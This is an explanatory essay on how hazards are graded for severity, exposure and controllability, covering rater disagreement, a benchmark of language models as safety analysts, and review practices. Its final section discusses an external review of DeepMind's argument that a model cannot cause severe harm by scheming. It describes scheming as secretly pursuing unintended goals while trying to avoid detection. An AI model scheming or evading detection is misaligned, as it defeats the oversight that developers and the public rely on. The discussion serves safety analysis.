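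Better rules might help the groups agree on a grade, but that grade could still be wrong. The workshop's rules rate a pod hitting a standing pedestrian at 10 km/h as S0, meaning no injuries. The rule of thumb in *SAFARI* rates the same collision as S3, the most severe class. Two teams using different rules could therefore each be unanimous and still give grades at opposite ends of the scale. Some of the workshop's rules also look wrong. For example, they rate a pod less than a second from a collision as easier to control at 12 km/h than at 10 km/h.

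People also disagree about harms from software that doesn't control machinery. *Farsight* (2024), which describes a tool for developers of AI applications, had seven people rate 895 possible harms, with three ratings per harm. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. They rated only how strongly they agreed that a harm was "likely to happen" or "severe", so each person could interpret those words differently.

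Experts don't necessarily agree on severity. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's answers about mental health. Only about 19 per cent of the variation in their severity scores reflected real differences between the answers. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones, because they disagreed in principle about what an AI system should do in such conversations. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement.

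Raters agree much more when they answer narrow questions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examined security threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents. Eight raters practised on two examples and then rated 21 specific factors for each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity from their answers. In 111 of 120 cases, the result matched the original severity band, which came from a single person. The study therefore shows that people can apply the method consistently, but not that its grades are right.

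### Language models as safety analysts

If experts disagree, a company might hope that a language model could grade hazards more consistently and cheaply. *SAFARI*, published in September 2026, tested nine models on cases from real car projects. In all 3,000 cases, a car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed and people nearby vary. Safety engineers had already rated each case. Two reviewers trained on the definitions and on difficult examples then checked the ratings. They agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

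The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at grading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score for the integrity level, 0.261 out of 1. This measure gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common level. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had the highest share of correct answers, 53 per cent.

The researchers tried each model with two kinds of prompt, making 18 set-ups in all, and compared the models with a simple program that follows a few fixed rules. The program applies the *SAFARI* rule of thumb for severity, and rates controllability by whether there is a driver and how close the other road user is.

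| Rating | Score of the simple program | Best score of a language model | Set-ups that the program beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The program never beat the best model, but an engineer can read all its rules in a few minutes and see why it gave a particular grade. A company that uses a model instead loses that transparency in exchange for slightly better grading of severity and a larger improvement in grading exposure.

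Some of the models' errors were dangerous. The models gave no integrity level to 15 per cent of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C, and to 41 per cent when asked to reason step by step before answering. A carmaker that trusted those answers would develop the affected functions with ordinary quality management alone. The models also graded some hazards too high. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down from about 40 km/h. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and chose B, but the model classed the situation as nearly uncontrollable and gave it a D.

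The benchmark uses the engineers' ratings as the correct answers, but other engineers might have chosen differently, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, and they might grade better, but a company should test them on its own cases before relying on them.

Language models may be more useful for finding hazards than for grading them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of a controller, an action and one of four ways the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or give a reason it doesn't apply.

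Tetteh and colleagues had models from five companies list unsafe actions for an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed an average of 45 per system, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list may contain real hazards that GPT-4o missed, or it may contain padding. If GPT-4o missed fatal hazards, a grade based on its list could be too low.

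They also gave the tool 21 written principles, such as not inventing safety standards. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, these raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Better behaviour doesn't guarantee a complete list of hazards, so engineers still have to look for ones the tool missed and remove any it listed that aren't real.

### Pressure on the people who grade

People who set grades often have an interest in the result. Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry always tends towards lower integrity levels to save money. This can affect the grade even if nobody invents figures, because the average rating will fall if a manager questions every high rating and accepts every low one.

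Lack of time can prevent the analysis altogether. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 subjects for analysis and completed eight. They dropped seven because the participants didn't have time, and three because the person responsible thought the analysis was unnecessary. That person was always in charge of the unit or process being analysed, and so might have had to deal with any problems the analysis found.

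Teams also dismiss events they have never seen. In the handbook *Risk Assessment*, Lee Ostrom and Cheryl Wilhelmsen describe a 1990 meeting where new engineers discussed the risks to a research reactor in the desert. Someone suggested that a large airliner might crash into it, and people laughed. The book presents the attacks of 11 September 2001 as proof that they were wrong to laugh. It gives no source for the story, and the attacks don't show that such a crash was probable, because none of the hijacked aircraft hit a reactor. But the engineers were wrong to dismiss the idea without estimating its probability or asking whether someone might crash an airliner deliberately.

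Conversely, people can overlook common events. The two hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' study did not list missed doses, the failure that staff in the same hospitals reported most often. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly overlooked that a robot vacuum might encounter someone asleep on the floor. Incident reports and visits to the places where people use a machine can reveal hazards that experts in a meeting would miss.

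Hindsight distorts judgement too, because people who know how events turned out find it hard to remember how uncertain they were beforehand. Since the Cruise accident, for instance, it seems obvious that a driverless taxi might drag someone trapped underneath, so an investigator may blame analysts for ignoring a danger that almost nobody would have noticed. Hindsight can also make people too relaxed, because a near miss in which nobody was hurt may look like proof that the system is safe.

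### Making grades easier to check

One remedy is for a second team to grade the hazards independently and look for bias in the first team's assumptions. Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for carmakers because it takes too much time and too many people. It would take less of both to use a second team only for borderline cases, where a small change in one rating would alter the required integrity level. The second team should finish its own grades before seeing the first team's, and its members' pay shouldn't depend on when the product goes on sale.

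Written reasons also help, particularly when experts' initial scores differ widely. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that, in a hazard analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, individual scores for 17 of 34 possible failures differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The team then agreed on final scores at a meeting. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* describes another radiotherapy analysis, in which two physicists scored the failures separately and the team discussed their differences until it reached a consensus, but did not formally record those differences. A final score of 5 could then mean that both physicists chose 5, or that one chose 1 and the other 9. A later reviewer would want to know which, because the physicist who chose 9 may have known of a danger that the other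 had missed.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that analysts record the evidence behind each controllability rating, such as the results of tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. A reviewer could then trace a rating such as C2 to its evidence instead of having to take it on trust.

Written estimates also make it easier to decide whether an accident should change a grade. Suppose analysts excluded death from a drone's grade because they estimated that it kills someone in one of every 5,000 losses of control. If someone dies within the first 100 losses of control, the estimate is probably wrong, because if it were right, the chance of a death that early would be only 2 per cent. If the first death comes at about the 4,000th loss of control, there is no reason to doubt the estimate, because it implies a 55 per cent chance of at least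 one death by then. Without a written estimate, the analysts might react to both deaths in the same way.

Companies should not wait for a death before regrading a system, because a near miss, a new model or a move to a busier place can also change the probabilities. In the hospital trial, reported harm prompted only one of the eight completed analyses, while the other seven followed new processes or recent changes.

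### General-purpose AI

Analysts can list most of the ways a falling drone might hurt someone, but they can't do this for a general-purpose language model. The same model may write software and answer a patient's questions, and the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the user does with it. Without a list of outcomes, analysts can't add up the probabilities of the severe ones and compare the total with a cut-off.

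Khlaaf argues that such models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risks without defining the conditions of use. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. If a hospital uses a model only to summarise patients' notes for doctors, its analysts can ask how often a doctor would fail to notice a wrong summary and how badly it could harm the patient. The same model would need a separate grade for controlling an infusion pump.

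This works for a hospital that controls how its staff use the model. A developer that offers a model to millions of people has much less control over its use, and some of the worst possible harms are not specific to any one application.

Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), found that DeepMind had provided no criticality analysis, which determines how rigorous a safety argument needs to be, as a severity grade does for a machine.

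DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the argument either, and in other work had left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers therefore defined it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers then tried to apply the car industry's three ratings. They gave severity the highest rating. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", since the model could affect billions of people if staff throughout Google used it on products such as Search and Android. Controllability was uncertain because a scheming model would try to avoid detection. They concluded that the argument needed a high level of rigour.

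The reviewers' conclusion is reasonable, but their ratings don't mean the same as they do for cars. For cars, exposure is how often a car is in a particular driving situation, but the reviewers used it for how many people and systems the model could affect. The top severity class for cars also starts well below the hundred or more deaths in their definition. Most importantly, their severity rating is based on conceivable harm, because it reflects what a scheming model could do, not how often scheming would lead to severe harm.

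Nobody has the data to grade these systems by probable harm. To rule out a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster by counting cases, DeepMind would need about 3,000 in which a model schemed and no disaster followed, and no responsible company would try to collect them. But a developer can list the accounts, software and machines that a model has permission to change, even if the developer can't list everything the model might do with them. A developer that removes the model's permission to change Android's code closes one direct route to severe harm without estimating how probable that harm was.
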